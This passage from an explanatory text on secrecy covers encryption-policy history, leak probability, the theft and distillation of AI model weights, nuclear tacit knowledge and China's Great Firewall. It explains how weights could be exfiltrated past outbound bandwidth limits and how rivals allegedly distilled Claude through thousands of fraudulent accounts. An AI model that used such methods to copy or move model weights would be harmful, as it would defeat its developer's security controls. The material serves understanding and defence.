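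Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one. The majority held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can express ideas and so counts as speech. The government required a licence before publication, and officials could refuse one whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. Applicants could not appeal to a court.

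The case did not settle whether code is speech, though people often cite it as if it did. The court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the lower court without a new decision.

In September 1999, the White House announced that it would lift nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption products. Whether the controls had worked until then depends on their purpose. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute, quoted by Kehl and colleagues, found "no discernible impact on national security" and predicted that American business would lose $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Government Is Dealt Blow on Encryption Code Restraints* also reported critics'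 objection that criminals and terrorists could use strong programs from other countries. This is a good objection if the aim was to keep strong encryption from everybody who wanted it. But the State Department official whose statement the Ninth Circuit quoted was worried about losing access to foreign communications, and most people use whatever comes with their computer. The controls kept weak encryption in many ordinary products for most of the 1990s, though outsiders can't tell how much intelligence the NSA gained from this.

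Many web servers still supported the weak ciphers after the export rules ended. In 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that worked because these servers accepted the short RSA keys that exporters had used in the 1990s. An attacker could trick some modern browsers into using one of these keys and then factor it within hours.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to give Americans strong encryption while keeping copies of the keys. Its engineers had designed a microchip for telephones, the Clipper chip, to do this.

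1. Each chip contained a serial number and a permanent secret key of its own.
2. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave one to NIST and the other to the Treasury Department. This arrangement is called key escrow. Combining the two parts bit by bit, as with a one-time pad, produced the key, so either agency alone learned nothing.
3. At the start of each call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh key. The chip encrypted this call key with its permanent key and sent the result down the line together with the serial number, in a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field.
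4. Police with legal authority to listen could read the serial number, obtain both parts of the permanent key, and use it to recover the call key and then the conversation.

The cipher itself, Skipjack, was secret, which went against Kerckhoffs's advice. To reassure the public, the government let a panel of outside experts examine it. They found no shortcut for breaking it and estimated that it would take 36 years for trying every key to become as cheap as it already was for DES, the standard cipher of the time. Skipjack's 80-bit keys were 24 bits longer than DES's 56-bit keys, and making up for that difference takes 36 years if computing costs halve every 18 months.

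The objections were mostly to key escrow. Only two of the 320 comments NIST received were positive. Diffie argued that public-key encryption had freed people from having to trust a third party with their keys, and that escrow brought that need back. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would use the one code whose keys US agents held when others were on sale.

In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the access field. A receiving chip worked only if the field passed a check, but the check was just 16 bits long, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could have a computer try random fields until one passed, then talk under a strong government cipher while police could recover nothing from the field.

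Kehl and colleagues call this the "final death blow". It seems unlikely to have been decisive on its own, since a 32-bit check would have made the same trick take 65,536 times as long. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the deciding factor was the industry's warning that escrow would hold back the global growth of American technology companies. The failure of later versions of the plan supports this view. They replaced the government agencies with private escrow agents and offered companies easier exports in return, but foreign customers had little reason to buy a product whose keys were available to American police, and in 1997 the European Commission rejected the idea.

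Only one commercial phone ever included Clipper, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which sees the same danger in mandatory security features for AI chips. Buyers were free to refuse Clipper, so its failure is weak evidence about what would happen if a government made escrow compulsory. Technically skilled criminals would still get round such a law, as the US National Research Council warned in 1996, but most people would probably not try.

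### The case for lawful access

With a warrant from a judge, police and intelligence agencies can search a house or tap a telephone, and most people accept this as a fair balance between privacy and safety. But strong encryption creates records that the agencies cannot read even with a warrant. In 2014, after Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default, FBI director James Comey said that this would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law".

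Default encryption matters to this argument because it gives careless criminals the same protection as spies. In the 1990s, a criminal who wanted encryption had to find it, install it and use it correctly, and many did not bother. The agencies add that metadata is a poor substitute for content. It may show that two suspects spoke on the night before a robbery, but not what they said, which a jury will want to know. In cases of child sexual abuse, the images are often the main evidence, and a company that cannot see what its users send cannot report it.

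Some officials have also tried to answer the technical objections. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could silently add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra member. The company could do this without changing the cipher. Users rely on it to supply the public keys that their phones encrypt to, so it could add one more key and suppress the notice that somebody had joined. This is the same impersonation attack as the one on Alice and Bob, but carried out with the company's help.

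### The reply of the cryptographers

The best-known reply is "Keys Under Doormats", a July 2015 report by fifteen specialists, including Diffie, Blaze and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA. The journalist Steven Levy, quoted in MacStories' *Clipper Chip Redux*, noted that many of them were veterans of the first dispute. They argued, in effect, that giving some people access weakens security for everyone, and they gave several reasons.

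A system that keeps keys for the police can't delete them after each session, so it loses the protection that deletion gives to old messages. Police access also adds complexity to systems that are already hard to secure. Whoever holds the spare keys becomes a highly attractive target for foreign spies. And if a company can open messages for the FBI, the government of every other country where it sells phones will ask for the same, including governments that jail journalists.

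These arguments are about risk and don't prove that safe access is mathematically impossible. Defenders of access point out that companies already guard keys that would be disastrous to lose. Apple signs its software updates with a secret key, and someone who stole it could make malicious software look like Apple's own. The cryptographers can answer that Apple controls this key itself and uses it for one purpose, while thousands of police forces would need an access system every day. The disagreement is largely about whether an organisation can use a key that often, for that many people, without losing control of it. The example of the 50 keyholders suggests that this would be hard.

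### Salt Typhoon

In 1994 the US Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen in. Kehl and colleagues explain that privacy groups won a concession under which a company does not have to decrypt what its customers have encrypted, unless it supplied the encryption and has the key.

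In autumn 2024, American newspapers and then the government revealed that hackers working for China, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into US telephone companies, at least nine by the White House's later count. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by American court orders. A list of wiretaps is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it may show which of its agents are under suspicion.

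Opponents of lawful access took this as proof that they were right, and it does weaken the claim that only authorised people will use an access system. It is less clear how much the wiretap rules contributed. The hackers got into many networks through ordinary weaknesses in equipment, and companies would keep call records for billing even if police didn't want them. A clearer example is the Greek case of 2004 and 2005, in which intruders switched on dormant wiretapping software in Vodafone's exchanges and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

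Salt Typhoon supports the other half of the cryptographers' case more strongly. People who used end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys, lost metadata to the hackers but not the content of their messages. In December 2024 CISA, a US government agency, advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, although the FBI had long complained about the technology.

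### Orders to Apple

Britain has gone further than most democracies in demanding access to encrypted data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can order a company to maintain the ability to hand over readable data, and the company may not reveal the order. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such an order, covering users' encrypted backups worldwide. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature under which only the user has the keys. Without it, Apple holds the keys to most backups and opens them for police who have a warrant.

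Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which refused in April 2025 to keep the case's existence secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order in September, this time limited to British users.

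The British state gained something without Apple having to weaken any cipher, because Apple now holds the keys to the backups of new British users who would have chosen the feature. These users can still encrypt files with another program before storing them, but few will.

### Scanning on the user's device

A government can also leave the cipher and the keys alone and have the phone examine content before encrypting it. In August 2021 Apple announced such a system for photos that users were about to upload to its storage service. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with a list of fingerprints of known child abuse images. The fingerprint was a kind of hash that stays nearly the same when somebody crops the photo. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff could inspect the matching photos and report the user.

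Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year, but within weeks outsiders had extracted the fingerprinting program and made harmless pictures that matched other pictures' fingerprints. Critics' more serious objection was that users couldn't check what was on the list, and that a government that wanted to find people with a banned cartoon could demand that Apple add it. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and gave it up in December 2022.

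The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 that would let authorities order messaging services to search for such material, including new images and attempts by adults to groom children. New images are much harder to find than known ones. Suppose that users of a service send 10 billion pictures a day, that one in a million is illegal, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would find 9,000 illegal pictures a day and raise 10 million false alarms. The figures are invented, but as in traffic analysis, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections when the targets are rare.

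The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted services. The member states argued for another two years, and in November 2025 their Council adopted a position that dropped compulsory scanning but would let companies continue to scan voluntarily. The Council and Parliament then had to negotiate a common text. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator require scanning, but the government said while passing it that the regulator would do so only when the technology was good enough.

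Encryption alone could not keep a message private if the sender's own phone scanned it for someone else. In Timothy May's distinction between links and nodes, a scanner makes the node transparent. Skilled offenders could encrypt a picture on another machine first, so the scanner would mostly catch people who did not know about it or did not care.

### Getting the message without breaking the cipher

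In most investigations the police don't need a new law, because the content is readable at the endpoints. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* opens with a 2016 case in which the FBI went to court to make Apple unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of the two killers in an attack in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it could not get in without Apple's help, but it dropped the case weeks later, after an outside company found a way in.

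The police can also demand the key from its owner. British courts can impose up to two years in prison for refusing to hand over a key, or up to five in cases involving national security or child abuse. American courts disagree on whether the constitutional right against self-incrimination covers a passcode. Compulsion works better for minor crimes than for serious ones, because someone facing twenty years for what is on a disk may prefer to serve two for withholding the key.

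Informants can read encrypted messages without breaking the encryption, because the messages are meant for them. Ross Ulbricht ran Silk Road, an anonymous drug market on the Tor network, and encrypted his laptop. One of his staff was an undercover federal agent. In October 2013 this agent started an online chat with him to make sure he was logged in, while other agents watched him in a public library in San Francisco. Two of them distracted him by pretending to quarrel, and a third took the laptop while it was open and unlocked.

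Police have used the same approach against whole networks. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, at prices that mostly criminals would pay. French police found its servers in France, and in spring 2020 French and Dutch investigators installed software on the phones that copied messages while they were unencrypted. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in June 2023 that investigators had obtained about 115 million conversations from more than 60,000 users, and that the operation had led to 6,558 arrests and the seizure or freezing of nearly €900 million.

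The police could read messages sent on ANOM phones without breaking in. After American authorities shut down a similar phone company in 2018, a developer working on a successor offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. The FBI and the Australian police let criminals sell the phones to other criminals. The phones sent each message with strong encryption and sent a hidden copy to a server whose keys the police held. This was key escrow, like Clipper, except that the customers didn't know about it and so had no reason to choose another product. By June 2021, when the police ended the operation, they had collected 27 million messages from about 12,000 devices in more than 100 countries and made over 800 arrests.

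The criminals who bought these phones spent a lot of money on secrecy, which suggests that even careful people are bad at judging whether a device protects them. But each operation took years and targeted a group that police already suspected, and neither would let a government monitor everyone else's communications. The operations also stopped working once they were discovered. EncroChat warned its users on the night of 12 June 2020 to throw their phones away, after police had been reading their messages for more than two months.

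## Can leaked information be contained or recalled?

A radio signal that left its antenna one second ago is about 300,000 km away, and because nothing travels faster than light, no signal sent now can catch it. A leaked message travelling by fibre-optic cable could be overtaken, because light is slower in fibre. The message would need at least 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the world, while a radio signal could get there in about 67. A radio warning sent within 33 milliseconds of the leak would therefore arrive first. But nobody notices a leak that quickly, and the recipient would still have to be willing to delete the message.

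### Burned paper and lost poems

In a March 2015 blog post, *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered whether physics guarantees anyone a minimum of privacy. A person's secrets are safe from everybody outside their future light cone, the part of space and time that a signal from them could ever reach. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, that includes anyone in a galaxy more than a few tens of billions of light years away. Closer observers are harder to exclude. If someone burns the only paper with a secret on it, no technology that Aaronson can seriously imagine would recover the text. But the microscopic laws of physics preserve information, so he can't rule out that a civilisation in the very far future could reconstruct the text from the smoke and ash.

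Such a civilisation would need almost all the traces. In a comment under the post, Aaronson considers *N* unknown bits thoroughly mixed together. Each measurement halves the number of possibilities, but an observer learns almost nothing about any particular bit until they have made nearly *N* measurements. Someone who collected 90 per cent of the traces would therefore recover almost none of the text.

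In *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past*, a set of slides from a talk at Harvard, Charles Bennett (2009) argues that some information is permanently lost to people on Earth. He estimates that each square metre of the planet's surface sends about 10³⁰ bits a year into space as heat, a hundred million times as much as the rock beneath it can record. Catching up with that information would require travelling faster than light, so some secrets can never be recovered.

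For a leaked file, the number of copies matters much more than these limits. Burning the paper works because it is the only copy. Bennett calls information "public and permanent" when it is so widespread that erasing every copy is infeasible. He also lists famous works that vanished. Sappho's poems disappeared gradually after her dialect of Greek died out, as people stopped teaching them and discarded the manuscripts. The Chinese emperor Qin Shi Huang had books burned in the third century BC. The *Classic of Music* may have perished then, but Confucian scholars had memorised many of the other books and later reconstructed them.

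### How likely is a leak?

The earlier calculation for 50 keyholders works for any number *n* of people who each leak a secret within a year with probability *p*, independently of the rest. All of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the information, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent with 10 holders, 63 per cent with 100, and 99.996 per cent with 1,000. To cut the risk with 1,000 holders to 1 per cent, each would have to be about a thousand times less likely to leak, so it is usually easier to tell fewer people.

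The risk of a leak grows with time just as it does with the number of people who hold the secret. If ten people each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking every year, the chance of at least one leak passes one half after about seven years and reaches 63 per cent after ten, the same as for 100 people in one year. A group of ten is therefore likely to keep a secret for a year but unlikely to keep it for a generation.

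Recalling a leaked file is at least as hard as preventing the leak. If 1,000 people have downloaded it and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of obeying an order to delete it, the chance that they all obey is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The authority issuing the order would also need a list of the 1,000 people, which it rarely has.

The risks from real holders are not independent. An employer can vet and watch its whole staff, which lowers *p* for all of them at once. But a single break-in at a shared server exposes the information however loyal they are.

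### Large files and short secrets

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fills 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. Copying it takes about 13 minutes over a line that carries 10 gigabits per second, about 22 hours over a 100-megabit line, and about three months over a one-megabit line.

A developer can use these delays for protection, because a model's answers take up far less room than its weights. A data centre that produces a million tokens of text per second for its customers, at about 4 bytes per token, needs to send out only 32 megabits per second. If the developer limits the outgoing line to that speed, a thief needs almost three days to copy the weights and has to cut off every customer to do it. A thief who uses 1 per cent of the line to avoid attention needs more than nine months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model with a better one. Anthropic said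 in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic for this reason.

A thief could partly get around the limit by rounding each weight to 4 bits, which halves the size of the file and makes the model slightly worse. An employee who can plug in a storage device could avoid the line entirely by copying the weights to a one-terabyte memory card, which is about the size of a fingernail.

It does not protect a short secret. A 256-bit key passes through the same 32-megabit line in 8 microseconds, and a person can memorise an idea for a better training method. Documents fall in between. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, took more than a thousand files about the company's AI chips and data centres in 2022 and 2023. According to prosecutors, he copied the text into a note-taking program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026,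 but a conviction cannot undo what anyone has learned from the files.

### A number on a T-shirt

Film studios encrypted HD DVD and Blu-ray discs with a system called AACS. In February 2007, a member of an online forum published a 128-bit key, written as 32 hexadecimal digits, that unlocked the discs then on sale. Few people outside the forum noticed for two months. Then the body that licenses AACS sent legal demands to websites that displayed the key, and on 1 May the news site Digg began to delete posts containing it. Digg's users responded by posting it widely, and that evening its founder, Kevin Rose, announced that the site would stop deleting the posts. A Google search for the key returned 9,410 pages that afternoon and nearly 300,000 the next morning. People printed it on T-shirts, set it to music and drew a flag whose colours encoded most of the digits.

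The licensing body had already arranged to use a new key for new discs, but by the end of May somebody had published that one too. As with the WikiLeaks passphrase, a new key could not protect anything encrypted with the old one. The studios kept selling Blu-ray discs for many years because most buyers had no interest in decrypting them.

### Leaked and published weights

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta used takedown notices to get some copies removed from websites, but this did not affect copies on people's own machines. Within days, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. In July, Meta published a successor, Llama 2, and let almost anyone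 download it.

Since then, many developers have published weights deliberately. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to release the weights on 27 July. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on several tests, including programming tests, and trailed only the two companies' flagship models.

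Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about a year. K3's results are consistent with a gap of months. These comparisons may understate the gap, since some developers tune their models to do well on tests, and a closed developer may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. Even so, a government that kept weights secret would probably delay the spread of a capability by months, and perhaps by a year or two.

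Someone who has the file may still be unable to use it. At 8 bits per weight, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 35 H100s. LLaMA's smallest version spread to laptops because it needed little enough memory to run on one.

### Learning from a model's answers

A competitor can also copy part of what a model does without seeing its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600, and Alpaca followed instructions in much the same style as OpenAI's model. Later that year, Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating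 Proprietary LLMs* that models trained this way picked up the original's style much better than its knowledge.

Developers now say that rivals are distilling on a far larger scale, to copy reasoning as well as style. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of putting more than 16 million questions to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced those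 that Anthropic closed.

A single question of this kind looks harmless. Anthropic says that it found the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request, and that it traced them to particular companies through network addresses and other metadata. But MiniMax still moved faster than Anthropic. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

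The numbers in Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), are much larger. The report blames seven laboratories based in China. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, 23 million by Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Alibaba's operators allegedly added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. Moonshot allegedly sent some of its own customers' questions to Claude without telling them, so that it could collect the answers.

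The US government has made similar accusations. In April, a White House memo accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Lawfare doubted that the White House plan would frighten anyone. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, which called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build their models (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

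Most of the replies have come from the Chinese government. Its Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the claims (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). When Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, said the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). SenseTime is one of the seven companies in Anthropic's September report.

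The Ministry has a point about double standards. Computer Weekly notes that many people have accused American developers of training on other people's work without permission. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. This affects whether the complaint is fair, but not whether the copying took place.

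The evidence of distillation is hard for outsiders to check because the accusers hold the account records. In July, a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. China's Foreign Ministry answered that the country's progress came from "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*), and some researchers complained about a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). One piece of public evidence comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. This suggests that K3's training data contained a lot of text from Claude, but Claude's answers are all over the internet, so some of that text could have got there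 without a secret campaign.

Even if all the allegations are true, it is unclear how much the copying helped. If an average answer has 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges come to 46 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the 10 trillion in the earlier training example. A model can't get most of its general knowledge from so little text. It might still learn a lot about reasoning or using tools, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in these skills with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Imitators also need many chips of their own, which Anthropic cites as a reason for export controls on chips. Anthropic's estimates deserve some caution because it has long supported such controls and competes with the companies it accuses.

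A limit on outgoing data can't prevent distillation, because the answers are what the company sells. Refusing to sell them works better. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. According to Infobae, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, found its defences too difficult to get past, and targeted an older model instead.

### Hydrogen bombs and tacit knowledge

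The history of nuclear weapons is the best-known evidence that secrecy can work for a long time. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and eight decades later only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though it is less clear how much of this is due to secrecy.

In early 1979, Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government sued, arguing that information about nuclear weapons is secret by law from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against publication in March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry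 and skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article.

The injunction delayed the article by about half a year and failed as soon as one other person published. But no rush to build hydrogen bombs followed. Five countries had tested one by 1979, and since then only India and North Korea have claimed to, though many foreign experts doubt India's claim. Something other than ignorance of the principle kept other countries from building one.

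The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argue that designers rely on judgement acquired through years of practice alongside more experienced colleagues, and that nobody can write all of it down. They say people could "uninvent" the bomb in the sense that, if testing stopped and the experienced designers retired without training successors, the skill would fade and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it.

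Part of their evidence is that countries with excellent information still needed years. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the first Soviet test came only in August 1949. British scientists had worked on the American project, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. But both countries also had to produce plutonium, which takes reactors and chemical plants, so we can't tell from these cases how much of the delay was due to missing skill.

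An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. The government's weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from public sources. In about three years, they produced a design that experts considered workable. They never had to build it, though, and unwritten skill seems to matter most in manufacturing. In the 2000s, the United States wanted to make more of a classified warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and nearly all the people who knew the process had left. Engineers needed years to make it again, partly because the original process had relied on an impurity that nobody had known was important.

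This argument covers only part of AI. Training a leading model probably takes a good deal of unwritten skill, which moves between companies mainly when people do. But the weights contain the results of that skill, so whoever steals them can run the model with ordinary software without knowing how it was made, just as a thief could use a working bomb without knowing how to design one. Training the next model would still require the skill and the chips, although some research needs few chips.

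### How well do AI companies guard their weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, provides the most widely used standard for measuring the security of model weights. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery, and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a company at that level could probably stop.

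| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

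In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that any company would need years of further work and help from national security agencies to reach level 5. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most attackers, but it excluded state-backed attackers and sophisticated insiders from that claim. This is roughly level 3, except that level 3 also covers insiders. Developers publish too little for outsiders to place them on the scale with confidence, but no leading developer has publicly claimed level 5. A determined state could therefore probably steal a leading model today, though it is not publicly known whether any state has done so.

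To reduce the number of holders, RAND recommends that a company keep the weights on a few closely guarded systems and let very few employees copy them. The company can also encrypt the weights and divide the key, as the Clipper plan did, so that no single employee can leak it. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives one other point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder alone learns nothing, but any two can draw the line and read off the key. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders.) If ten holders each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.4 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent when one is enough.

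A model has to be decrypted before it can run, which gives a thief another chance to steal the weights. Nvidia's H100 has a mode that reduces this risk by keeping the weights encrypted on their way to the chip and preventing even the machine's administrator from reading the chip's memory while it runs. Encryption protects the anonymous leakers whom Timothy May predicted, but it also lets a company run a model on somebody else's computer without handing over the weights. It would also make the weights as hard for an inspector to read as for a thief.

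## How well does imperfect censorship work?

A company loses control of its model weights once a single copy leaks. Internet censorship is easier because it can still work when a few million citizens read a banned newspaper, as long as hundreds of millions do not. China has filtered foreign websites since at least 2003, and its network had more than 700 million users by 2016. Its record is the largest test so far of whether imperfect control can achieve its aim.

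### How China filters the internet

The part of the system that faces the outside world, known as the Great Firewall, combines several methods. In address blocking, network equipment discards packets bound for the numerical address of a banned server. Name blocking works one step earlier, when a browser looks up the address that belongs to a banned site's name and the firewall replies with a false one. These false replies can also disrupt communication outside China. *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) describes an experiment that found such interference by sending lookups to several million addresses in the country.

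The firewall also inspects traffic for banned words or signs of a banned service, and breaks the connection when it finds them. If a foreign server looks suspicious, the firewall can contact it and check how it responds.

Inside China, the government leaves much of the censorship to companies. Chen and Yang (2018), in a draft of *The Impact of Media Censorship*, explain that Chinese news organisations censor themselves or follow orders from the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, while social networks such as Weibo and WeChat filter posts by keyword and delete others after they appear. Encrypting the connection to a social network does not protect a user's posts from this censorship, because the company is at the other end and reads them.

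### Blocking traffic because it looks random

Ordinary encrypted web traffic begins with a recognisable exchange between the two computers. Some tools for getting past the firewall encrypt everything from the first byte, so a censor has no such exchange to recognise. On 6 November 2021, users in China reported that these tools had stopped working.

Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out the reason by experiment. They rented servers in Beijing and San Francisco and sent test messages between them. When a message triggered the firewall, the firewall cut off the sender from that part of the receiving server for up to three minutes, which showed the researchers which messages triggered it. The firewall blocked only about 26 per cent of the connections that met its criteria, apparently at random, so they sent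 each message up to 25 times. This left about a 1 in 2,000 chance of overlooking a block.

One early test used 256 messages, each consisting of a different byte (a group of eight bits) repeated 100 times. The firewall blocked 40 of them, and every one of those 40 bytes had exactly four 1s and four 0s. There are 70 such bytes in all, but the other 30 stand for printable characters such as letters. From this and further tests, Wu and colleagues inferred a rule that looks only at the first packet of data. The firewall lets a connection through if that packet

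- starts like ordinary web traffic,
- contains enough printable text, or
- has an average of at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 ones per byte.

The censor blocks any traffic that fails all three tests. Well-encrypted data fails them because it averages about four ones per byte, just as eight coin tosses average four heads. The censor doesn't need a definition of encrypted traffic because it treats all unrecognised traffic as suspect. The randomness that hides a message's content therefore makes the message easier to spot.

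A rule this crude also blocks innocent traffic. The researchers tested it, without blocking anything, on 1.7 billion connections on the network of the University of Colorado Boulder, where they expected few people to be evading censorship. It would have blocked about 0.6 per cent of them, or nearly 10 million. Applied to the whole internet, it would mostly have blocked people who were not trying to evade censorship.

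China seems to have limited the damage by using the rule sparingly. Of 5.5 million foreign addresses that the researchers tested, 98 per cent were unaffected, and the rest belonged mainly to data centres that rent servers to anyone. Applying the rule to only a quarter of connections reduces false alarms by a further three-quarters, but a regular user of a banned tool who opens ten connections still has a 95 per cent chance of triggering the block at least once.

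Even so, the tools' developers began to adapt within about ten weeks, and their changes still worked in February 2023. According to slides by Wu, the firewall stopped this kind of blocking on 15 March 2023. The method had disrupted some of the most popular tools at low cost, but for most of the 16 months it was in use, it worked only against people whose software was out of date.

### Free access that few students used

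An estimated 1 to 8 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly got past the firewall in the 2010s, though the tools cost at most $25 a month and some were free. Chen and Yang (2019) tested what would happen if people no longer had to pay for access or search for a tool.

In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing. Of these, 331 already used a circumvention tool, so the researchers tracked them separately. They assigned the other 1,476 at random to four groups:

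| | Not encouraged to read foreign news | Encouraged to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| **No free access** | 185 | 328 |
| **Free access** | 313 | 650 |

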